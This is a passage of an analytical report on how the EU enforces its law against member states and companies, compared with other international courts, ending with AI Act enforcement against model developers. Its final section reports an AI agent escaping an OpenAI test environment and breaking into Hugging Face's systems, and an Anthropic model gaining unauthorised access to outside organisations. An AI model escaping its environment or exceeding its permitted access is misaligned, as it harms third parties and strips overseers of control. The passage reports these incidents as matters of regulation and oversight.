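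In the disciplinary case, Poland contested about €320 million in deductions. It argued that it had owed nothing since July 2022, when it replaced the chamber. The General Court rejected this argument in February 2025 because the Court of Justice had reduced the fine only from April 2023, and Poland owed the full rate until then.

Because of these rulings, a government is unlikely to avoid the cost of a fine while it remains in the EU, but it can still decide that its policy is worth that cost. Hungary's daily fine comes to €365 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of the national budget.

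### Conditionality

The EU can put far more pressure on a government by withholding EU funds. In December 2020 it adopted a regulation that makes payments from its budget conditional on the rule of law, which includes independent courts and effective prosecution of corruption. The Commission must show that a breach affects, or seriously risks affecting, the management of EU money in a sufficiently direct way. The Council then decides by qualified majority, normally 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population, so one or two friendly governments cannot block the measure.

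Hungary and Poland held up the EU's seven-year budget to resist the regulation. They relented when the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use it until the Court had ruled on its validity. The Court upheld it in February 2022. Parliament has complained about the delay, and the European Commission (2026) cites the pending judgment in its defence.

The Court accepted the regulation because it protects the EU's budget and does not punish breaches of the rule of law in general. A member state that let a company train a large model without a licence would therefore lose money under the regulation only if its conduct also put EU funds at risk.

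In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, which the EU pays to help poorer regions catch up. Its concerns included corruption and public contracts. The Council also barred new EU grants to many Hungarian universities, which Orbán's government had placed under trusts run largely by its allies.

The EU was withholding other money from Hungary under separate laws. The rules on cohesion funds require states to respect fundamental rights when they spend the money, and the EU's pandemic recovery fund would pay Hungary only after it completed 27 reforms ("super milestones"). The legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele write in Verfassungsblog (2026) that two or three of the measures sometimes covered the same problem. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the EU was still blocking a total of roughly €18 billion.

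In May 2026 Magyar and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on the reforms that would release €16.4 billion, around 13 percent of Hungary's annual budget, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026). Of this, €10 billion would come from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion from cohesion funds. €2.2 billion of the cohesion money depended on further steps to protect academic freedom, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026).

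The Council lifted the 2022 measures on 13 October 2026. That released €4.2 billion and reopened the EU's student exchange and research programmes to the excluded universities, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Hungary had already lost most of the other €2.1 billion, because suspended commitments lapse after about two years. On 20 November the Commission approved part of the recovery payment, according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

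### Article 7

The EU's most severe penalty for a member state is in Article 7 of its other main treaty, the Treaty on European Union. It lets the other governments suspend some of a state's rights, including its vote in the Council, for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's values, which include democracy, the rule of law and human rights.

The procedure has a preventive stage and a sanctions stage. In the preventive stage, the Council can declare by a four-fifths majority that there is a clear risk of a serious breach. In the sanctions stage, the leaders of all the other member states must agree that the breach exists, and the Council can then suspend the accused state's rights by qualified majority. Unlike a permanent member of the UN Security Council, the accused government has no vote at either stage, but any one of the other governments can block sanctions by voting against the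 finding of a breach.

The Commission started the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto sanctions against the other. The Council held hearings but never even voted on whether there was a clear risk. IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* attributes the deadlock over Hungary to a lack of support among member states. Many governments may have been reluctant to condemn a partner whose vote they needed on other matters, or to set a precedent that others could use against them.

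The Commission ended the Polish procedure in May 2024, after a change of government. The Hungarian one is still open. Parliament planned to send a fact-finding mission to Hungary in late October 2026 and expected to decide early in 2027 whether to withdraw the case, which would take a two-thirds majority, according to Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*. One obstacle is a 2021 law restricting what children may see or read about homosexuality and gender transition, which Magyar's government had not offered to repeal.

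A ruling on the same law has given the Commission another way to defend the EU's values. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the law violated Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists those values, as well as specific EU rules. Wahl (2026) notes in *Hungary* that the Court had never before found a breach of Article 2. The Commission can therefore challenge an attack on the EU's values through an ordinary infringement case, which no other government can veto and which could later lead to fines. The Court limited such cases to manifest and particularly serious breaches.

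### Did money or elections change conduct?

Both governments made concessions under financial pressure while they were still in power. When Poland replaced its Disciplinary Chamber in 2022, it was paying €1 million a day in fines and waiting for about €35 billion in recovery funds that the Commission had made conditional on that step. Hungary set up an anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority, in the same year, while trying to avoid the suspension of its cohesion funds. In 2023 it also strengthened the council that represents its judges.

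These changes were limited. Poland's new chamber only got its fine halved. The Commission decided at the end of 2024 that Hungary's proposals on the university trusts were insufficient, and Hungary had offered nothing new to recover the suspended cohesion funds, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. Orbán's government seems to have changed what it could without weakening its hold on power.

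Hungary's veto also gave it leverage over the EU. On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that the judicial reform was good enough to release €10.2 billion. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported that EU leaders were due to discuss Ukraine the next day and that Hungary had already linked its votes on Ukraine to its EU money. The Commission said Hungary had met the legal conditions, but the European Parliament was unconvinced and sued the Commission in 2024. The timing makes it hard to count the release simply as a reward for reform.

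Much larger changes followed the elections. In Hungary, Magyar's government amended more than 100 laws within months and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it. Magyar had campaigned on fighting corruption and recovering the frozen money, so he would probably have made some of these reforms anyway. The money gave him a reason to hurry, since Hungary would lose the recovery fund payments unless it completed the reforms tied to them by 31 August 2026.

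Poland's experience is a reason not to overstate what withholding funds can achieve. In February 2024, two months after Donald Tusk's government took office, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion based on a reform plan, although a president allied with the previous government could veto the necessary laws. Morijn and Scheppele think the Commission moved too quickly. They want it to pay Hungary only when the new laws are in force and officials are applying them.

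Asylum policy is the best test of how far financial pressure can change a government's conduct when its preferences stay the same, because Magyar shares much of Orbán's position on borders. Neither the fine nor the election had brought Hungary into compliance by early December 2026. If Hungary lets the emergency measures expire at the end of the month and replaces them with lawful ones, the fine will be part of the reason, since Magyar would have had little other reason to negotiate.

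The withheld money may also have helped to bring about the change of government. Magyar told voters that Orbán had cost them billions in EU funds, but they were also unhappy about corruption, rising prices and public services, and nobody can say how many votes the frozen funds changed. Any effect was slow, as Orbán remained in office for more than three years after the Council suspended the cohesion funds and for nearly two after the Court imposed the asylum fine. The European Policy Centre's *Closing the compliance gap in migration and asylum after Hungary's elections* observes that the Commission avoided escalating the asylum dispute as the election approached. It warns that other governments may conclude that they too can ignore rules they dislike, and the Czech government has already rejected the EU's new asylum laws.

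## How well EU enforcement works and whether it can be copied

Most governments give in long before the Court could fine them, so Hungary's asylum fine is not typical of EU enforcement. In *Paths to Compliance*, Tallberg (2002) counted 15,577 letters of formal notice that the Commission sent to twelve member states between 1978 and 2000. The Commission followed up 38 percent of them with a reasoned opinion and took only 11 percent to the Court of Justice. In 1999 it closed 1,900 cases, about 94 percent of them before a referral and 763 before sending a formal letter.

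### Sanctions and assistance

Tallberg credits the EU's combination of help and pressure, two approaches that the management and enforcement schools usually treat as alternatives. The EU pays poorer regions to adapt, gives new members extra time and issues guidance on unclear rules. If a state still breaks a rule, the Commission publicises the breach, threatens to sue and eventually sues. It wins about 90 percent of its cases.

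States break EU law both because they are unwilling to comply and because domestic obstacles get in the way. Germany had little trouble with the EU's air pollution directives, which followed its own approach, but Spain faced heavy costs and refused to carry out the directives. Finland had a constitutional problem, because its self-governing Åland Islands make some of their own laws and their delays exposed the whole country to proceedings. After Finland found a way to deal with this, new cases against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

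Help and persuasion alone had not been enough. Before the Court could impose fines, governments ignored a growing number of its judgments. One dispute with France ended only after fines became possible, fifteen years after the complaint and eleven years after the judgment. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission asked for fines in 21 cases, and in all but one the government backed down before the Court imposed any.

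The Commission may drop a case because it is weak or politically awkward, so a closed case does not prove that the government complied. Tallberg's figures leave out breaches the Commission never discovered. The Commission relies heavily on complaints from citizens and companies, and an unlicensed AI training run might not prompt any.

### The fall in Commission cases

Tallberg's data end shortly before the Commission began to bring far fewer cases. *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone 2022), a draft of an article published in *World Politics* in 2023, counts 95 new cases in 1978, 1,952 in 2004 and 643 in 2018. Referrals to the Court rose from 15 in 1978 to 259 in 2004, then fell to a low of 34 in 2016.

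Kelemen and Pavone attribute the fall to forbearance, a deliberate choice not to enforce the law. They interviewed 24 people, most of whom had worked at the Commission. Several remembered that José Manuel Barroso, a former Portuguese prime minister who became Commission president in 2004, was surprised when heads of government kept complaining to him about cases he had never heard of. Civil servants had opened these cases without consulting the Commission's political leaders. Barroso began taking a wheeled suitcase of briefing papers to summits.

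Barroso needed those governments to support his proposals for new laws. His office took more control over enforcement. From 2008, departments had to try a confidential dialogue with the government concerned, called EU Pilot, before opening most cases. Kelemen and Pavone report that the civil servants almost unanimously opposed it.

They also test more flattering explanations for the drop in Commission cases. States had probably not become more law-abiding, since ten countries joined the EU in 2004 and complaints to the Commission reached record levels. Private lawsuits and Commission cases had risen together for decades, which suggests that one did not replace the other. The Court did not send more of the Commission's cases to the larger panels of judges that hear important disputes, as it should have if the Commission was concentrating on serious breaches, as it said. The number of cases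 recovered only partly when EU Pilot became optional in 2016, which suggests that EU Pilot explains only part of the drop.

The interviews are good evidence that politics mattered, though some of the interviewees had lost an internal argument and had reason to describe the winners as political. Hofmann (2026) offers a partly different explanation in *What Happened to Centralised Enforcement?*. The EU was passing fewer directives, so governments had fewer deadlines to miss. The number of new directives in each Commission's term accounts for about 75 percent of the variation in referrals, but the comparison covers only eight terms.

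Hofmann's data also suggest that the change came later. The Commission decided on about as many referrals in Barroso's first term as in the previous five years, then about two-thirds fewer in his second. This timing fits the introduction of EU Pilot better than Barroso's arrival in office.

Fewer directives cannot fully explain the decline in cases, because cases based on the EU treaties also became rare. Excluding cases over unreported laws, which the Commission opens almost automatically, nearly all of the decline was in cases against the fifteen older member states. For example, the Commission decided to take Italy to court 92 times in Barroso's first term and 10 times between 2019 and 2024.

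By Hofmann's count, the Commission has decided to refer only 219 cases based on regulations to the Court of Justice since 1978, and it has admitted that it does not monitor regulations systematically. This matters for AI because the licensing rule could be a regulation, and the Commission has had little practice in checking whether states enforce those.

### The Commission's reply and the latest figures

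The European Commission denies that less litigation means weaker enforcement. *Enforcing EU law* (2024), its reply to the EU's auditors, argued that dialogue is often the most effective way to get a state to comply. The Commission conceded that cases take a long time, but said that complicated ones need careful work and governments must have a fair chance to respond. It refused to report each year on whether it met its own time targets, saying this might reward speed over thoroughness. The auditors had found that correcting a breach could still take years, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points to slow processing of infringement procedures*.

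The European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025) gives figures in support of dialogue. The Commission resolved two-thirds of the early dialogues it closed in the first seven months of 2025, and settled 95 percent of formal cases without referring them to the Court. That settlement rate is almost the same as Tallberg's for 1999, but it is compatible with both accounts, since an enforcer that avoids confrontation will also settle most of its cases.

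Some academic critics of Kelemen and Pavone took a middle position. In a letter to Politico titled *Though in need of reform, the watchdog is still watching*, Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022) praised Kelemen and Pavone's work on a neglected problem but maintained that the Commission was still doing its job under rules that needed reform.

The European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026) criticises the Commission's reluctance to go to court even over clear and persistent breaches. It also regrets that the Commission published no annual monitoring report for 2024, the first gap in over forty years. Open cases rose from 1,461 in 2023 to 1,493 in 2024 and 1,559 by July 2025.

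The Commission opened 552 infringement cases in 2025 and closed 554, according to Bonini (2026), *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*. Twenty of the 71 referrals included a request for a fine. New cases now average about 20 per member state each year, down from 78 in 2004.

Enforcement may be increasing. The Commission reported acting against some 2,000 breaches in the year to July 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued*, 2026), though that total probably includes older cases.

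The EU is good at getting member states to implement its laws eventually, but they still routinely miss the deadlines. In September 2026 the Commission opened cases against nearly every member state over missed deadlines, including 18 over new electricity rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Earlier that year it had written to 23 states about a consumer credit directive, as CNA's *Daily News* records. Most of these states will probably pass the missing laws within a year or two.

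### Foreign policy and national security

The Court of Justice has little power over the EU's common foreign and security policy, on which governments normally decide unanimously. The treaties let the Court check that this policy does not intrude on other EU powers, and review sanctions against particular people and companies. In 2024 the Court slightly extended its power in a case brought by relatives of people killed or missing in Kosovo, who had complained about an EU mission's investigations. It held that it could hear such claims if they did not directly concern political or strategic choices.

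National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. A government may withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and it may depart from some EU rules to protect arms production. The Court may not review whether a police operation was valid or proportionate.

A government cannot escape EU law just by citing security, however. In 2008 the Court ruled against Italy for buying helicopters from Agusta without competitive bidding, because Italy meant some of them for civilian use. In 2020 it held that EU law covered a British requirement for telecoms companies to give bulk data to the intelligence agencies, because the requirement imposed duties on private firms.

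By the same reasoning, an EU licensing rule could probably cover a private developer that sells to intelligence agencies, but probably not a model that a defence ministry trained for its own armed forces. Even the EU's unusually strong system therefore doesn't cover the uses of AI that rival governments may fear most.

### Why the EU might be an exception

Much of the EU's advantage in enforcement comes from allowing parties other than governments to start cases. Member states almost never sue one another, partly because they fear retaliation. Tallberg compares the EU with the world trade system, where only governments can bring disputes. They brought fewer than five a year before 1995 and about thirty a year in the World Trade Organization's early period. By comparison, the European Commission was opening more than 800 cases a year, and national courts were sending the Court of Justice about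 175 questions a year. National courts also decided many more EU law cases themselves, and their independence is the most common explanation for the EU's success.

Economic interdependence may matter too. EU countries sell about 60 percent of their exported goods to one another, so many companies have a reason to challenge trade barriers and most governments have a lot to lose if the market breaks up. But countries that trade heavily with each other don't always create strong courts. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, yet when Canada, the United States and Mexico created the North American Free Trade Agreement in the 1990s, they chose not to give independent institutions powers comparable to those of the EU's.

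The shared budget lets the Commission collect fines by deducting them from EU payments, as it did with Hungary and Poland. It also lets other governments withhold far larger sums.

Governments in the EU also bargain constantly, on subjects from fishing quotas to sanctions, so a government that ignores a judgment on one subject may find less support on another. This bargaining can also weaken enforcement, because the Commission needs the same governments' votes. In Kelemen and Pavone's account, the Commission relaxed enforcement after 2004 for this reason. Hungary later used its veto over aid to Ukraine while it was seeking the release of its funds.

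All these pressures depend on the state staying in the EU. Any member can leave by giving notice, though only the United Kingdom has done so. Membership ends two years after notice unless the two sides agree on a different date.

### Brexit

The United Kingdom was one of the EU's more compliant members, yet it came to reject the institutions that enforce EU law. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission took 4.4 percent of its British cases to the Court of Justice, compared with 20 percent of its Italian ones. Voters chose to leave by 52 to 48 percent in June 2016 for reasons that included immigration and a wish to make laws at home, not because of a fine or any single judgment. Prime Minister Theresa May then made ending the Court's jurisdiction in Britain a central aim.

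Leaving the EU was slow and expensive for the United Kingdom. It left on 31 January 2020, after agreeing to pay its share of past EU commitments, which the government put at more than £30 billion. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, has assumed that Brexit will eventually make British productivity about 4 percent lower than if the country had stayed. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called Brexit a failure and went to Brussels to seek a better deal, according to Eunews.

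The Court kept some of its power over the United Kingdom after Brexit. In September 2023 it fined the country €32 million for letting owners of pleasure boats use low-tax diesel, a breach that dated from its EU membership. The Court also keeps the final say on the EU rules for goods that apply in Northern Ireland.

No other member has left since the United Kingdom did. Marine Le Pen's party in France once wanted a referendum on membership but dropped the idea. Most members would lose more by leaving than the United Kingdom, which had kept its own currency and border controls and paid more into the EU budget than it received. Hungary and Poland received much more than they paid, and they defied the Court for years without proposing to leave.

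### The Andean Tribunal

The Andean Tribunal of Justice is a test of whether the EU's legal design is enough by itself to work elsewhere. Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela copied much of that design when they agreed in 1979 to create the Tribunal, which opened in Quito in 1984. National judges could send it questions, and their regional organisation's secretariat could take governments before it. The Tribunal also adopted direct effect and primacy.

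The political scientist Karen Alter and the legal scholar Laurence Helfer studied the result over many years and collected their work in *Transplanting International Courts* (2017). The Tribunal had become the third most active international court by number of rulings, but more than nine in ten of those rulings concerned intellectual property, mainly patents and trademarks.

Andean law worked well in that field. In the 1990s the member states had set up or reformed specialised agencies to register patents and trademarks. When companies challenged the agencies' decisions in national courts, the courts referred questions to the Tribunal in Quito, and the agencies followed its answers, even under outside pressure. In the early 2000s the Tribunal held that Andean law did not allow Pfizer a further patent for using Viagra's active ingredient to treat impotence, although the company and the US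 government had pushed for such patents.

Elsewhere, governments often kept trade barriers that Andean law forbade, and few companies sued. Alter and Helfer also found the Andean judges more cautious than European judges were in the 1960s. The Andean judges had no equivalent of the pro-integration lawyers, scholars and national judges who had organised to support the Court of Justice, bring it test cases and defend its rulings.

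The Andean countries also depended little on one another. They sent less than a tenth of their exports to each other, and the American market mattered more. In 2006 Venezuela announced that it was leaving the Andean Community in protest at the trade agreements Colombia and Peru were making with the United States.

### Two African courts

The Southern African Development Community (SADC), then a group of fourteen countries, opened a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, in 2005. Individuals could sue a member state there if its own courts gave them no remedy. In 2007 Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, challenged his government's seizure of farms without compensation for the land, and dozens of other farmers joined him. The Tribunal ruled in November 2008 that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to a court and discriminated against them because of their race. It ordered Zimbabwe to protect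 those still on their land and to compensate those already evicted.

Zimbabwe refused, and in January 2010 its High Court declined to register the judgment, holding that enforcing it would be contrary to public policy. The Tribunal reported the breach to the leaders of the SADC states. They responded in August 2010 by ordering a review of the Tribunal and leaving expired judgeships unfilled, and the following year they stopped it from hearing any cases. In 2014 they adopted a replacement protocol under which only states could sue.

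South African courts did more for the farmers than the SADC leaders had. They enforced the Tribunal's order that Zimbabwe pay legal costs, which led to the auction of a house the Zimbabwean government owned in Cape Town. In 2018, South Africa's Constitutional Court also ruled that the country's president had acted unlawfully by helping to strip the Tribunal of its powers. But these rulings could not return the farms or reopen the Tribunal.

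The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) survived a similar attack. Since 2005, individuals have been able to bring human rights cases to it without going to their national courts first. In 2008 it held that Niger had failed to protect Hadijatou Mani, whose family had sold her into slavery when she was twelve. The court awarded her 10 million CFA francs (about $20,000), which Niger paid.

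The Gambia, which had lost a case over a missing journalist, proposed in 2009 to restrict the court's powers, and the other governments refused. Alter, Helfer and the legal scholar James Gathii compared the two episodes in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (2016). In West Africa the proposal had to pass through a committee of legal experts, which gave lawyers and campaign groups time to oppose it. In southern Africa the heads of state acted with little consultation.

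The ECOWAS court's own officials have estimated that governments carry out only about a third of its judgments. Niger had complied with an earlier judgment that cost it $20,000. But after soldiers overthrew its president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023, they ignored the court's order to release him and restore him to office. In January 2025 Niger left ECOWAS together with Mali and Burkina Faso.

### The European Court of Human Rights

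The European Court of Human Rights falls between these courts and the EU. Anyone who claims that a Council of Europe member state has violated their rights can apply to it, normally after trying the national courts. As in the EU, individuals have used this right to apply far more effectively than governments have used their power to sue one another. But the Court cannot strike down a national law or fine a state for ignoring a judgment, and the Council of Europe has no large subsidies to withhold.

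States usually pay the compensation the Court awards, but they take much longer to fix the law or practice behind the violation. At the end of 2024, the Committee of Ministers, which monitors compliance, had about 3,900 judgments still open, not counting those against Russia. Many were recent or repeated an earlier finding, so a better measure is the share of "leading" judgments, those that reveal a new problem, that are still open. In recent years, between two-fifths and half of the leading judgments from the previous decade have remained open.

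If a state persistently refuses to comply, the Committee can ask the Court to declare a further violation. It first used this power in 2017 against Azerbaijan, which released the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov the following year. The procedure did not secure the release of Osman Kavala, a businessman and human rights campaigner imprisoned in Turkey. The Court called for his release in 2019, but a Turkish court sentenced him to life imprisonment in April 2022, and he remained in prison after the Court found that July that Turkey had disobeyed it.

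The Committee's last resort is expulsion. Russia passed a law in 2015 that allowed its Constitutional Court to declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable, and in 2017 the Constitutional Court blocked an award of €1.87 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The Council of Europe expelled Russia only in March 2022, in response to its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the human rights convention that September. Expulsion removed the little influence the Strasbourg court still had over Russia. The Strasbourg court can still rule on what Russia did before that September, but Russia disregards its judgments, and Russian citizens can no longer apply to it about anything Russia has done since.

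### Which explanations survive

These courts differ in too many ways for a firm ranking of causes, but the comparison most strongly supports the importance of domestic institutions. Andean law worked where national agencies and courts applied it, and the SADC Tribunal's main judgment failed when Zimbabwe's government and High Court both refused to give effect to it. A court's independence is not enough, because somebody also needs a reason to sue. Economic interdependence helps to explain why so many European companies had a reason, but North American governments did not create a strong court even though their economies are also interdependent.

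What a state would lose by leaving also helps explain why EU enforcement works, although Brexit shows that a state may leave despite large losses. Niger's military rulers could leave ECOWAS when its demands threatened their power. Hungary's government would have lost much more by leaving the EU and stayed, although it still accepted large fines for years. The prospect of large losses can keep a state within reach of enforcement but does not by itself make the state comply.

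The shared budget explains less of states' compliance with EU law than one might infer from the recent fines. The Court of Justice established direct effect and primacy decades before the EU could fine a state or withhold money over the rule of law. States also pay compensation ordered by the European Court of Human Rights, though no subsidy depends on it. Fines and withheld funds matter most when a government has already decided to defy the Court of Justice. Repeated bargaining is the weakest explanation, because it gives governments a reason to comply but also gives the Commission a reason to overlook breaches.

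The SADC Tribunal and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body both stopped working after governments left seats empty, which suggests that enforcement also depends on how easily governments can disable a court. EU governments also appoint judges by common agreement, so one of them could block a replacement. But under the Court of Justice's statute, a judge whose term has ended normally stays until a successor takes over. To remove the Court's treaty powers, governments would also have to amend the treaties, and every member state would have to ratify the change.

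## EU enforcement against AI developers

When a company breaks certain EU rules, the European Commission can investigate and fine it directly, without help from the company's home government. The slow procedures that Hungary and Poland withstood for years apply to governments, not companies. The Commission has used its powers over companies in competition law since the 1960s, and it has had similar powers over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Most of these developers are American or Chinese, so the Commission's influence depends largely on how much they want to sell in Europe.

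### The precedent in competition law

EU competition law bars companies from fixing prices together or abusing a dominant position. Under a 1962 regulation and its successor, the Commission can demand documents, search offices and impose fines of up to 10 percent of a company's annual turnover. The Commission sets the fine itself, and a company that objects has to challenge it in court, whereas only the Court of Justice can fine a member state. If the company does not pay, national authorities can seize its assets in the EU through ordinary debt-collection procedures.

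Foreign companies have to obey these rules too. In 1988 the Court of Justice held that the Commission could act against wood pulp producers from Finland, Canada and the United States, all then outside the Community, because they had carried out their price agreement inside it. The Court later annulled most of the fines for lack of evidence. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, although the US authorities had approved it. The companies could not go ahead without the Commission's approval because both did too much business in Europe.

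Competition cases can take even longer than cases against governments. The Commission opened its investigation into Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

### The AI Act's powers over developers

The AI Act covers "providers", meaning companies that develop a model and make it available under their own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

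The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission. The threshold resembles the one in the hypothetical licensing rule, but a provider does not need the Commission's permission to train a model above it.

These duties began in August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission now has exclusive power to enforce them, which it exercises through its AI Office, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*. A developer therefore cannot look for a lenient national regulator.

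The first power is to request information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission ask for the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission can ask for the source code or for access through an API, which lets outside software use the model, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Unlike in competition cases, it cannot search a developer's offices.

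Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The last power, under *Article 101*, is to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The Commission's formula for daily penalties against member states would produce far less in a year, even for the largest state.

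The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the AI Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must let the provider respond to the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A fine is the only penalty the AI Act specifies for a provider that refuses to withdraw its model. A company could therefore, in principle, pay the fine and keep selling the model. It would risk further fines, and European customers might hesitate to buy a model that the Commission had declared unsafe.

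### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until the requests.

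Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

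The requests followed two incidents that became public in the summer. In one, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies about such attacks. The companies had already provided some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act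 Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson's more cautious account that the Commission had only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company had broken the Act.

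### Whether the research exemption applies

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Since both incidents happened during testing, the companies could argue that the Act did not apply.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, supports that reading. He told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escaped.

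An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

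The Commission's comparison shows why exempting escaped models would be dangerous, but the wording of the Act gives the comparison little support. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either for first use or for the company's own use in the EU. OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face, and breaking in was not the agent's intended purpose. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory.

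The first of the Commission's two better arguments is that a company may already be using a model internally while still testing it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that any deployment ends the exemption, including internal deployment. The Act's preamble supports this by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. But the preamble also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The law also requires some connection with the EU, such as European staff who use the system. Pistillo concedes that the question is still open.

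A separate exemption, which Pistillo reads narrowly, covers models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. EU chemicals law distinguishes small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from research meant to develop a product. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception might qualify for the AI Act's exemption, but a model that helps build the company's next commercial product would not.

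The Commission's second argument applies if the company sells the model in the EU, even if the incident happened before its release. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including its development. The Commission could therefore treat an escape as evidence that the provider had assessed the risks badly, without claiming that the escape itself put the model into service. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a similar theory. This seems to be the Commission's most promising argument, though it would not work against a developer that never offered the model in the EU.

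Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. That suggests OpenAI thought the Act might apply, but it may have reported the breach only as a precaution. If the Commission fines either company, the Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question, which could take years.

### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The wider office is larger, but much of its work concerns other parts of the Act or support for European AI companies. The evaluation unit has to examine models from several developers that release new ones every few months.

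The AI Office can hire independent experts for evaluations and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels matter because an ordinary customer cannot know what happened in a developer's internal test.

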